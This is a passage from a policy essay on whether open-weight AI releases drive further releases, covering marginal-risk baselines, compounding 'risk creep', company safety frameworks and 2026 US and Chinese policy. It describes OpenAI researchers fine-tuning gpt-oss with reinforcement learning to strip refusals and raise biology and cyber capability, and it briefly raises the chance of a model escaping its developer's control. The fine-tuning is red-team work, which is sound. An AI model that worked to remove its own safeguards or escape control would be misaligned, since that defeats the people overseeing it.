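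Ball argues convincingly that ChatBIT did not matter much and that its makers could have used something else. The argument is less informative about what would have happened if Meta had never published Llama. Ball dates the project to 2023 but compares models from late 2024, when Chinese developers had improved a great deal. Some of those better Chinese models may also have benefited from Llama's design or the software around it, so they might not have existed without Llama.

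Llama probably helped Chinese companies that wanted a product quickly more than it helped those already training large models, though even the latter may have gained some months. By 2025 Llama's help mattered much less, because Chinese developers had many of each other's open models to build on.

### What a good study would need

Published studies do not settle how much open releases sped up the development of later models. *Beyond the Binary* notes that there is little specific research even on the economic impact of open-weight models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that long-term US government bond yields rose about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical open release and tended to fall around closed ones. Investors may therefore expect open and closed releases to have different consequences, but bond yields can't show whether a release helped anyone build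 a later model.

The largest study of how models descend from each other is closer to the question. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, examined records of 2.56 million models on Hugging Face. They adapted a measure that researchers use to tell whether a scientific paper replaces the work it cites or adds to it. For each model, they looked at what other developers built in the next 90 days and calculated:

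MDI = (*X* − *Z*) / (*X* + *Y* + *Z*)

Here *X* is the number of new models derived from the model in question but not its parent, *Z* the number derived from the parent but not the model, and *Y* the number derived from both. If three new models come from the model alone, two from its parent alone and one from both, the index is 1/6, or about 0.17. A score of 1 would mean that everyone had moved to the new model, and −1 that everyone had stayed with the parent.

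Wei and colleagues could calculate the index for 29,286 models that had both a parent and descendants. The average was −0.53, with a large cluster near −1, so developers mostly kept building on the parent. One connected group, which includes GPT-2 and one of Alibaba's early Qwen models, contains 44% of the models in their network.

A lot of later work therefore builds on a few releases. But model family trees don't show what developers would have done if the model they chose had not been released. If Alibaba had never published Qwen, many of the same developers might have built similar models on Llama within weeks.

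A better study would measure when developers reached fixed levels of capability, rather than how many models they uploaded. It would also need private records of the weights, designs, data and model outputs each developer used, because companies such as Cursor and Harvey do not publish their models. Most importantly, some developers would have to gain or lose access to a base model for reasons unrelated to their own progress or to the general boom in AI. A leak is useful because the model's developer does not choose its date, but the LLaMA leak came so soon after the official release that the effects of the two are hard to separate.

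Meta's decision in April 2026 to keep Muse Spark closed may offer a better test of whether open releases speed up later models. Companies that had built their products on Llama lost their expected source of new weights, while those that had built on Qwen or Kimi did not. If the Llama companies then improved more slowly than the others, that would be evidence that open releases do speed up later models. If they kept pace, they might have switched to a Chinese model, which would show that Meta was replaceable but not what would happen if every developer stopped publishing weights.

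## How each release changes the standard for judging the next

An open release can make later releases more likely even if nobody builds on it. Developers decide whether a model is safe enough to publish partly by comparing it with what is already available, and every release adds to that.

Comparing a model with a baseline gives its marginal risk, as opposed to its absolute risk, which is the total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available.

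If a new model would help an unskilled person carry out a serious cyberattack, it adds a lot of risk compared with the technology of 2023. But if a rival published a model last month that gives the same help, the new one adds almost nothing to the post-AI baseline, which includes the rival's model. The first comparison measures how much more dangerous such models have made the world, and the second measures how much more dangerous the developer's own decision would make it. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent in specifying which baseline they use.

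### How small increases add up

Suppose developers publish 20 models in a row, each 4% riskier than the one before. Each developer accepts an increase of up to 5% over the riskiest model already public, so every release passes. If the risk starts at *R*₀, then after *n* releases it is:

*R*ₙ = *R*₀ × 1.04ⁿ

The risk more than doubles by the 18th release and reaches 2.19 times its starting level after the 20th. If the developers had kept comparing each release with the starting level, the second would have failed, because 1.04² is about 1.08, an increase of 8%.

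The 5% rule limits how much each release can add, but not how many releases there can be. A developer whose new model would add 8% could publish an intermediate version first, so that each release stays under 5%. More developers also mean more releases per year, even if each developer is as cautious as before.

The risk compounds because developers tolerate a small increase with each release, then include it in the baseline for the next. If they accepted no increase over the riskiest public model, their releases could not raise the most dangerous public capability. But tests can't detect very small increases, so these can still add up even when developers intend to allow none.

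Nobody can measure risk to within 4%, and real releases are much less regular than this. The argument requires only that each increase in risk look small enough to accept. Alaga and Chen warn of the same pattern, in which each model appears to be a safe step from the last while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI then asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, which depends on what other developers have already published.

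An attacker can retrain an open-weight model, so testing only the released version would miss much of the danger. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not train such a model from scratch.

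They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it expert material, including laboratory protocols in which OpenAI's o3 had planted errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a program or system to find hidden text.

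Wallace and colleagues then compared the result with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four:

| Biology test | What it covers | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | about level with Kimi K2 |
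| ProtocolQA | errors in laboratory protocols | slightly ahead of R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | level with all three, within the noise |
| TroubleshootingBench | failed experiments based on unpublished protocols | clearly ahead of all three |

OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of the closed o3 that did not refuse requests. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. The extra training barely improved its performance in cybersecurity, where it remained below o3. None of the models completed a simulated attack on a network without hints. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model had not reached the High level in either field.

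Before the malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss, at least one other open model performed at or near its level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The comparison probably overstates the fine-tuned model's lead, because Wallace and colleagues did not give its rivals the same training. Some confidence intervals were also several percentage points wide, so the comparison could easily miss an increase as small as the ones in the 20-release example. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the fine-tuned gpt-oss averaged about 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with browsing. The baseline changed during testing, because Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking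 came out after that analysis was complete. It therefore did not include them.

OpenAI found that gpt-oss brought a small increase over the models already public and accepted it, and the next developer can now count gpt-oss among those models. OpenAI's fixed threshold would not have stopped the release either, since gpt-oss was below High. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could push capabilities to High or beyond without any one release making a clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

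### What companies' safety frameworks allow

Many AI companies publish a safety framework, a document that explains how they test for severe risks and which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. In a review for GovAI, a research organisation in London, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025. At least six of the thirteen referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models:

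| Company | Position in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | could adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High-capability model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | may adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | counts a model as critical only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without that particular model |
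| Microsoft | considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | considers how much a model adds to publicly available research and tools, which might include other models |

These positions were fairly new. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. The first frameworks from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not mention competitors' models in this way. Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, and by April 2025 the other five companies had all published frameworks with some version of the idea.

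Most of the clauses concern safeguards on closed models, not the publication of weights. Open releases can still trigger them, because a developer can't enforce safeguards on weights that anyone can modify. A capable open-weight model is therefore the clearest example of a rival without equivalent protection. Williams and colleagues describe what the frameworks permit, but report no case of a company lowering its safeguards for this reason.

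Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and the July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer contains the clause about lowering safeguards. Competitors' actions are still important in the new policy. Anthropic used to commit to keeping the absolute risk of its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the latter unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

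If Anthropic considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must now explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how this affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. These procedures are stricter than the old clause's. But Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as accounting for risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", which assumes part of what the futility argument is meant to prove. Anthropic may be unable to avoid these risks even though the developers creating them could, and those developers can likewise call the risks from Anthropic's systems unavoidable.

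Under the new policy, a comparison with competitors can raise Anthropic's standards as well as lower them. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors at a certain level of capability have contained catastrophic risk, it must match or exceed their protection, and delay its own models if necessary. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether its competitors have contained the risk.

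OpenAI's clause, in the marginal risk section of its *Preparedness Framework*, appears to still be in effect. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, indicates that the company still thinks its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the rest of the industry adopts them too. Meta also replaced its framework in April, with one that it called more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), so GovAI's description of the old one may be out of date.

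### The European exemption for weaker models

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, also has a moving baseline. Under Commitment 6 (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*), developers of the riskiest class of models promise to protect those models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

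For example, Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 allowed any company with a weaker closed model to stop protecting that model's weights under this commitment, unless an earlier open release had already done so. Neither the company's model nor its safeguards had to change.

I think this is the most defensible use of a moving baseline. Someone who steals an inferior model gains nothing they couldn't have downloaded. The exemption covers only inferior models, not similar or slightly better ones, so it allows no margin that could add up over many releases.

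That reasoning depends on comparing the right capabilities. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models on general tests but did much worse on simulated cyberattacks, so a closed model could be weaker than an open one overall and still be better at breaking into networks. Commitment 6 does not include a method for comparing models with different strengths. A company that used an average score could stop protecting a model that criminals would still have a strong reason to steal.

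The exemption covers only security. Under Commitments 4 and 5, developers must still decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and apply safety measures, even if a better model is free to download. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether developers may also use competitors' models as the baseline for judging safety risks.

### The case for comparing with what already exists

Williams and colleagues criticize the moving baseline but call marginal risk a sensible approach in general. They note that it is easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. If an equivalent model is already public, a developer that withholds its own may protect nobody, while researchers and businesses lose a model they could have used.

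The fullest defence from developers of open models is *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. It argues that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Z.ai has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the point is right within its limits.

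Tse and colleagues also argue that open releases can strengthen defences. Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own systems, adapt it to look for vulnerabilities, and respond to an attack without depending on a few closed providers. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to weigh a model's capabilities, likely users and setting against society's ability to withstand the harm it could cause. A model that is too dangerous to publish one year could be acceptable the next if people have fixed enough of the weaknesses it could exploit.

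In the 20-release example, suppose that better defences cut the risk by 4% after each release. This nearly cancels the 4% increase from new capabilities, because 1.04 × 0.96 is 0.9984, and after 20 releases the risk is about 3% below its starting level. A developer that looked only at capabilities would have concluded that the risk had roughly doubled.

This works only if defences keep up, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge. People can also easily credit a release with improvements that would have happened without it. If banks and hospitals are already replacing old software, the next model is less dangerous to publish, but the software replacement isn't a benefit of publishing it. Attackers can get a new model on the day of its release, while defenders may need months to fix the vulnerabilities it can exploit.

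Tse and colleagues also recommend basing the amount of safety testing on how a model compares with closed models. An open model that exceeds the closed frontier should get the most intensive testing, while one well below it needs only lighter measures. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it creates another moving baseline, this one controlled by closed developers. When Anthropic releases a better Claude, an open model with unchanged abilities falls further behind the frontier and could qualify for lighter testing. But the new Claude has monitoring and safeguards that the open model lacks, so criminals cannot get the same abilities from it as easily.

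### Where the comparison fails

A company can lower its safeguards without adding much risk only if it correctly judges that a rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that matching them would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that each judgement is difficult. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Rivals may exaggerate what their models can do, or withhold details of their safeguards for security reasons. Zhang notes that marginal-risk results can mislead without a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

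These problems are less serious when the rival model is open, since anyone can download it, run the same tests and see how easily its safeguards can be removed. But doing this properly takes a lot of work, and even OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model it compared with gpt-oss. Also, if a developer tests several public models and uses the one that scores as riskiest as its baseline, the baseline will be too high on average, even if each test is unbiased, because the developer will tend to pick a model whose score came out too high by chance.

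The comparison can fail even if the company measures capabilities perfectly, because some harms grow with the number of people who use a model. Williams and colleagues cite bad health advice and harm to users' mental health as examples. If one company's chatbot encourages delusions in vulnerable people, a second chatbot with the same fault will reach people who never used the first. A second model also adds to the risk that a model escapes its developer's control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%.

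Deliberate misuse may look different, since a criminal needs only one suitable model. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that would have to hold for another equally capable model without strong safeguards to add nothing:

- Criminals know about the existing model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely, because models have different strengths that an attacker can combine.

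How easily people can run a model also matters. Wallace and colleagues measured marginal risk only by test scores, but acknowledge that models may differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune. A new model that matched Kimi K3's scores but ran on a single desktop computer, instead of dozens of specialised chips, would add no marginal risk by that measure, even though it would give those capabilities to far more people.

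Even accurate comparisons can lower standards over time. Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the baseline and others follow to avoid losing business, and a slower process in which each company adds a little risk and nobody notices the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called the possible result "risk creep". Tse and colleagues agree that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound into a large one. So GovAI, OpenAI's researchers and a leading developer of open models all accept the basic point of the 20-release example, and mainly differ over what to do about it.

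Marginal risk is also a poor guide to responsibility. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who is exposed to asbestos in five mines over a career, when exposure in any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could correctly say that protecting the worker in that mine would have changed nothing. Courts in some countries would still hold every owner liable, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for a death that all of them helped to cause. The developers in the 20-release example have a weaker excuse than the mine owners, because each developer did add some risk.

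### Fixed baselines and caps on total risk

The simplest remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this for some purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, bases one biological and chemical threshold on how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. For the design of new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Both companies can therefore judge a model's danger against a fixed baseline and still consider competitors when deciding how to respond.

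Here is how different rules would affect the 20 releases:

| Rule | First release that fails | Final risk, if developers stop there |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% above the previous release | none | 2.19 times the start |
| At most 5% above the start | 2nd | 1.04 times the start |
| At most 50% above the start | 11th | 1.48 times the start |

With a fixed baseline, one developer's release no longer makes the next model look safer, at least for developers who follow the rule. They also don't have to assess their rivals. But if one company ignores the rule and publishes a model 60% above the baseline, a second company with an equivalent model must still withhold it, which puts that company at some disadvantage and perhaps does little to benefit anyone else. Anthropic's retreat from its commitment on absolute risk suggests that a company may not keep such a promise on its own. Anthropic changed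 its policy because it thought this situation was likely, even though, by its own account, the situation had not yet arisen.

A fixed baseline also does not add up the effects of several models. If ten companies each publish a model with risk 40% above the baseline, all ten pass the 50% rule, even if the harm grows with the number of users or attackers can combine the models. A cap on total risk would count the harm from all models together and subtract the effect of better defences. But it would require measuring absolute risk, and developers turned to marginal risk because that is difficult. Somebody would also have to decide who may use the remaining room under the cap. If it went to whoever published first, developers would have a reason to rush their releases.

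That probably requires a regulator, or at least an agreement among the main developers. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their models and whether each case is good enough. Alaga and Chen more modestly ask developers to specify their baseline, be more open about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Specifying the baseline would take almost no effort and would make it much easier to see whether standards were slipping, although it would not prevent that.

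As a partial remedy, OpenAI's clause requires the company to say so publicly if it lowers its safeguards because of a rival, and to keep them more protective than the rival's. If every developer followed this rule, none could drop below the least careful one, but all could drop most of the way to its level. The rule is also hard to apply to open weights. Once two equally capable models are free to download and people can remove the safeguards from both, it may make little practical difference which one had stronger safeguards.

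Tse and colleagues propose sorting models into three zones. A developer can fully publish a green model, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. The red lines mark unacceptable outcomes in areas such as biological and cyber threats, so a model that crosses one should stay private even if a similar model is already public. They also recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative capability trends have shifted the appropriate threshold for release. That review could catch the gradual increase that separate assessments miss. But they do not say which way the threshold should move, and a developer that wanted to publish could use the same trend as a reason to raise it.

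Any limit on open-weight models also needs a margin, because better post-training, like that behind GLM-5.3, could make weights that are already public more dangerous. That could push the total danger over the limit even if nobody published another model.

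## Whether belief in inevitability changes decisions

Developers may also respond to releases they expect but have not yet seen. Evidence that these expectations matter has to come from specific decisions by developers and governments.

For each decision, it helps to ask whether the people who made it gave inevitability as a reason, whether they did what that reason recommends, and whether another motive would have led them to the same choice. The question about other motives is the hardest, because a belief can be sincere and still make no difference. Suppose a developer values publishing a model at *b*, which covers customers, prestige and any public good it cares about. It thinks publishing would do harm *h* if nobody else released an equivalent, and it puts the chance that somebody soon will at *p*. If an equivalent model would do the same harm anyway, the developer publishes when:

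*b* > (1 − *p*)*h*

If the harm is 10 and the benefit is 3, the developer publishes only if it thinks an equivalent release by someone else is more than 70% likely. If the benefit is 12, it publishes even if it is sure that nobody else will. So belief in inevitability can change the decision only for developers who think the harm would outweigh their benefit if nobody else published.

Expecting rivals to publish can also raise *b*, because a company may gain more from releasing an open model when competitors are winning customers with theirs. One release would then lead to another through rivalry, even if nobody thought that withholding was futile.

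### EleutherAI and GPT-3

The clearest case of a developer citing inevitability is EleutherAI, a group of volunteers. After OpenAI decided to offer GPT-3 only through an interface, they set out to build a similar model and publish it. In *Why Release a Large Language Model* (2021), EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published its paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. OpenAI had estimated that it was at best about six months ahead of any replication, and EleutherAI listed six large models that well-funded organisations had already trained. EleutherAI also expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause nearly all the harm, and concluded that trying to keep the technology from bad actors was "futile".

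Connor Leahy, one of the founders, had made the same forecast early that year. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, he called cheap, convincing digital content "part of an inevitable trend" that would continue whether or not EleutherAI released a model.

EleutherAI accordingly published a series of models, ending with GPT-NeoX, which had 20 billion parameters. When released, each was the largest English model of its kind that anyone could download.

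But EleutherAI had other motives, and its main stated one was to enable safety research. Some of that research requires access to a model's weights, and some abilities worth studying appear only in large models, which academics could not afford to train. EleutherAI also had a practical reason to publish, because it lacked the hardware for a model the size of GPT-3 until CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, offered its own in exchange for an open model that its customers could use.

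EleutherAI's reason for publishing therefore seems to have been safety research, while its belief in futility seems to have removed an objection. It is hard to say whether EleutherAI would have published without that belief, because it considered models of GPT-3's size safe enough anyway, since GPT-3 existed and nothing terrible had happened. EleutherAI did not apply the futility argument to every model it might build. It said it would not release one of unprecedented size, such as a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

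The forecast was half right, since rich developers replicated GPT-3 but didn't release the weights to the public. EleutherAI had argued that if volunteers using donated computing could build such a model, almost anyone could, but its own largest model was only about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Much of what the public could download before an equivalent was available came from EleutherAI, so the group contributed substantially to a spread it considered unstoppable.

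### OpenAI's return to open weights

When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2. Soon afterwards, someone on Reddit asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about releasing weights. In the reply, which Willison reproduces, Altman said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was not the highest priority.

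OpenAI released gpt-oss that August. According to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman sounds alarm on China's next-gen AI advances*, Altman told reporters that without such a release, the world would have built mostly on Chinese open models. He said this was not the only factor in the decision, but it "loomed large".

This is good evidence that open releases by some developers made a release by OpenAI more likely, but poor evidence that the futility argument did. Someone who thinks withholding is futile believes their decision will change very little, whereas Altman expected OpenAI's decision to affect whose models people used. In the formula's terms, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised the benefit of publishing. Their models also made the harm look smaller, because OpenAI compared its own model with them in its risk test, but Altman did not give that as the reason for the release.

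Commercial reasons might have led OpenAI to publish model weights even without Chinese competition. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that business customers wanted the flexibility of open models, and that OpenAI found it harder to justify keeping everything closed as its lead narrowed. But OpenAI had not published a language model's weights for years, and it changed course within months of R1's release. Altman also named Chinese models, though he was under no obvious pressure to. Chinese models probably affected at least the timing of OpenAI's decision.

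The competition did not persuade OpenAI to publish its best model. Goldman reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025) that the company kept its most valuable technology closed. It launched the stronger GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), describes this as part of an unspoken consensus among American companies to publish models behind the frontier and keep the best ones closed. Meta had also delayed the release of its largest Llama model and cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models.

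The commentary opposes that consensus, partly by arguing that open alternatives "aren't inevitable". Frontier models cost so much to train that perhaps only a few companies with other income could afford to give them away, and perhaps only for a time. Advocates of openness have good reason to argue this way, because openness wouldn't need defending if it were inevitable.

Altman's forecast seems to have come true despite gpt-oss, at least in one marketplace. In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter, which sells access to models from many developers, were all Chinese, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

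### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16, 2026. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. The previous year, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would effectively have barred Americans from using their models without a licence. The White House had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation had stopped these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

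On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter defending open weights. It had 235 corporate signatories by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories mostly argue that open weights widen access, increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that modified copies of open models are hard to trace, but reply that outsiders can examine the models and fix their flaws, whereas a few closed models would be single points of failure.

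Only two passages come close to the futility argument. In one, the signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers already use. They take the attackers' access for granted, although it depends partly on what developers publish. In the other, they warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". If so, an American restriction would change where companies develop open models more than whether they develop them.

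American law can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model. But if American companies published nothing, Chinese companies might publish weaker models or publish them later, since each group learns from the other. The signatories don't claim otherwise. They warn mainly that America would lose business and influence, and that warning would still apply if the total number of open models fell.

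The signatories also had other motives. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, points out that wider use of AI means more chip sales for Nvidia. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that Nvidia benefits when many companies train models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, is just as sceptical about the other side, since open models threaten the high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

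OpenAI and Google both signed the letter after first abstaining, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Signing did not commit either company to publish anything, so the letter is better evidence of what they wanted from Washington than of how they decide whether to release their own weights.

Anthropic did not sign. In the reply it published on July 27, Dario Amodei also made a futility argument, but about a particular law. He wrote that forbidding American companies to use Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

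A few days earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* made the related point that a ban could be nearly impossible to enforce because anyone can download the weights. That is true of individuals, but the government could still act against companies that host the models or use them openly. One of Axios' sources described slower methods, such as rules for government purchasing and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. A ban would therefore work best against the businesses that Amodei considers harmless.

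Both arguments concern what happens after a developer publishes a model, and neither gives a developer a reason to publish. Amodei wants governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and to make passing them a condition of release. He recognises that the requirement would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons because it is in China's interest too. Someone who thought dangerous capabilities would inevitably reach everyone would have little reason to propose such tests.

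### What Washington decided

The government did not ban the models. In the week of the letter, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, defended open models and ordinary distillation but condemned covert, industrial-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction companies that did this and add them to the Entity List.

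On August 4 the White House showed the main American AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. It asks developers to voluntarily submit closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities but exempts American open-weight models, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The exemption therefore covers the models that nobody can recall, while developers can still change or withdraw the models the government would test. This makes some sense while open models are weaker, and officials may review them later if their capabilities jump. Limits on Chinese models were still being negotiated separately, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

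Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. In November officials were considering a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne reports that the aim was to discourage reliance on these models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

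The stated reasons for this restraint had little to do with inevitability. Officials had stopped the earlier plans because they wanted to protect innovation. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Malay Mail (2026) links the delay to a broader inability to act at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls.

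The same bureau had earlier exempted published weights from an export rule on AI models. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, it explained that the economic and social benefits of allowing publication without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The bureau could reverse that judgement if models became more dangerous.

Some policy writers do want Washington to treat likely futility as a reason against restricting AI. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because open releases and the communities that adapt them have spread innovation around the world. The R Street Institute wants policymakers to ask whether restricting one provider only determines who can use a capability easily and who must find another way. The question is useful, but forcing attackers to find another way may still help, since some of them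 will fail. If governments followed this advice, earlier open releases would become a reason not to restrict later ones, and the loop would run through policy as well as developers. So far, the public record does not show officials deciding on that basis.

On July 24, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List to protect American investment in frontier models. Four months later, officials had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies. Talk of a crackdown may have helped prevent one by alarming the companies that signed the letter, which would make it a small example of Merton's suicidal prophecy. But officials had stopped similar plans the year before without any such letter, so they might well have done so again.

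### Developers that held back

In 2026, several Chinese developers, including two of the most important publishers of open weights, withheld or limited their models. A developer convinced that withholding is futile would not bother to do it.

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It used the time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai argued that defenders needed an open model too. Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach of its systems, after the guardrails on leading American models kept them from helping.

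The delay implies that Z.ai thought two weeks could matter, even though it never doubted that it would publish. But Z.ai may also have had motives other than caution. It launched a website the same day listing more than 2,400 security flaws that its models had supposedly found, so a warning about the new model's power was also good publicity. It may have been thinking of Beijing too. China's Commerce Ministry had recently called in Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as severe as banning public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

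Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. A company that expected someone else to release the same hacking ability within weeks would have had little reason to weaken its own product. This kind of restraint may also last longer than delaying a release, since Casper's results for biology suggest that filtering is harder to undo than safeguards added later.

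Alibaba's reasons look more commercial. In April 2026 it launched two new Qwen models only as hosted services, and Z.ai kept a version of GLM-5 closed at about the same time. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* explains that companies that train models need to make money. When Chinese models were clearly worse than the leading American ones, releasing them openly won users and attention that the companies could not have won otherwise, but better models are easier to sell. Alibaba has since kept its flagship Qwen4-Max closed too.

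If this commercial explanation is right, open developers should publish less as they catch up, the opposite of the loop, because they have more to lose by giving their best work away. Alibaba fits that prediction, but Moonshot does not, since it published Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro when they were among the strongest models in the world. Either company could have made its choice without believing that capabilities will spread regardless.

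### Beijing's reasons for openness and control

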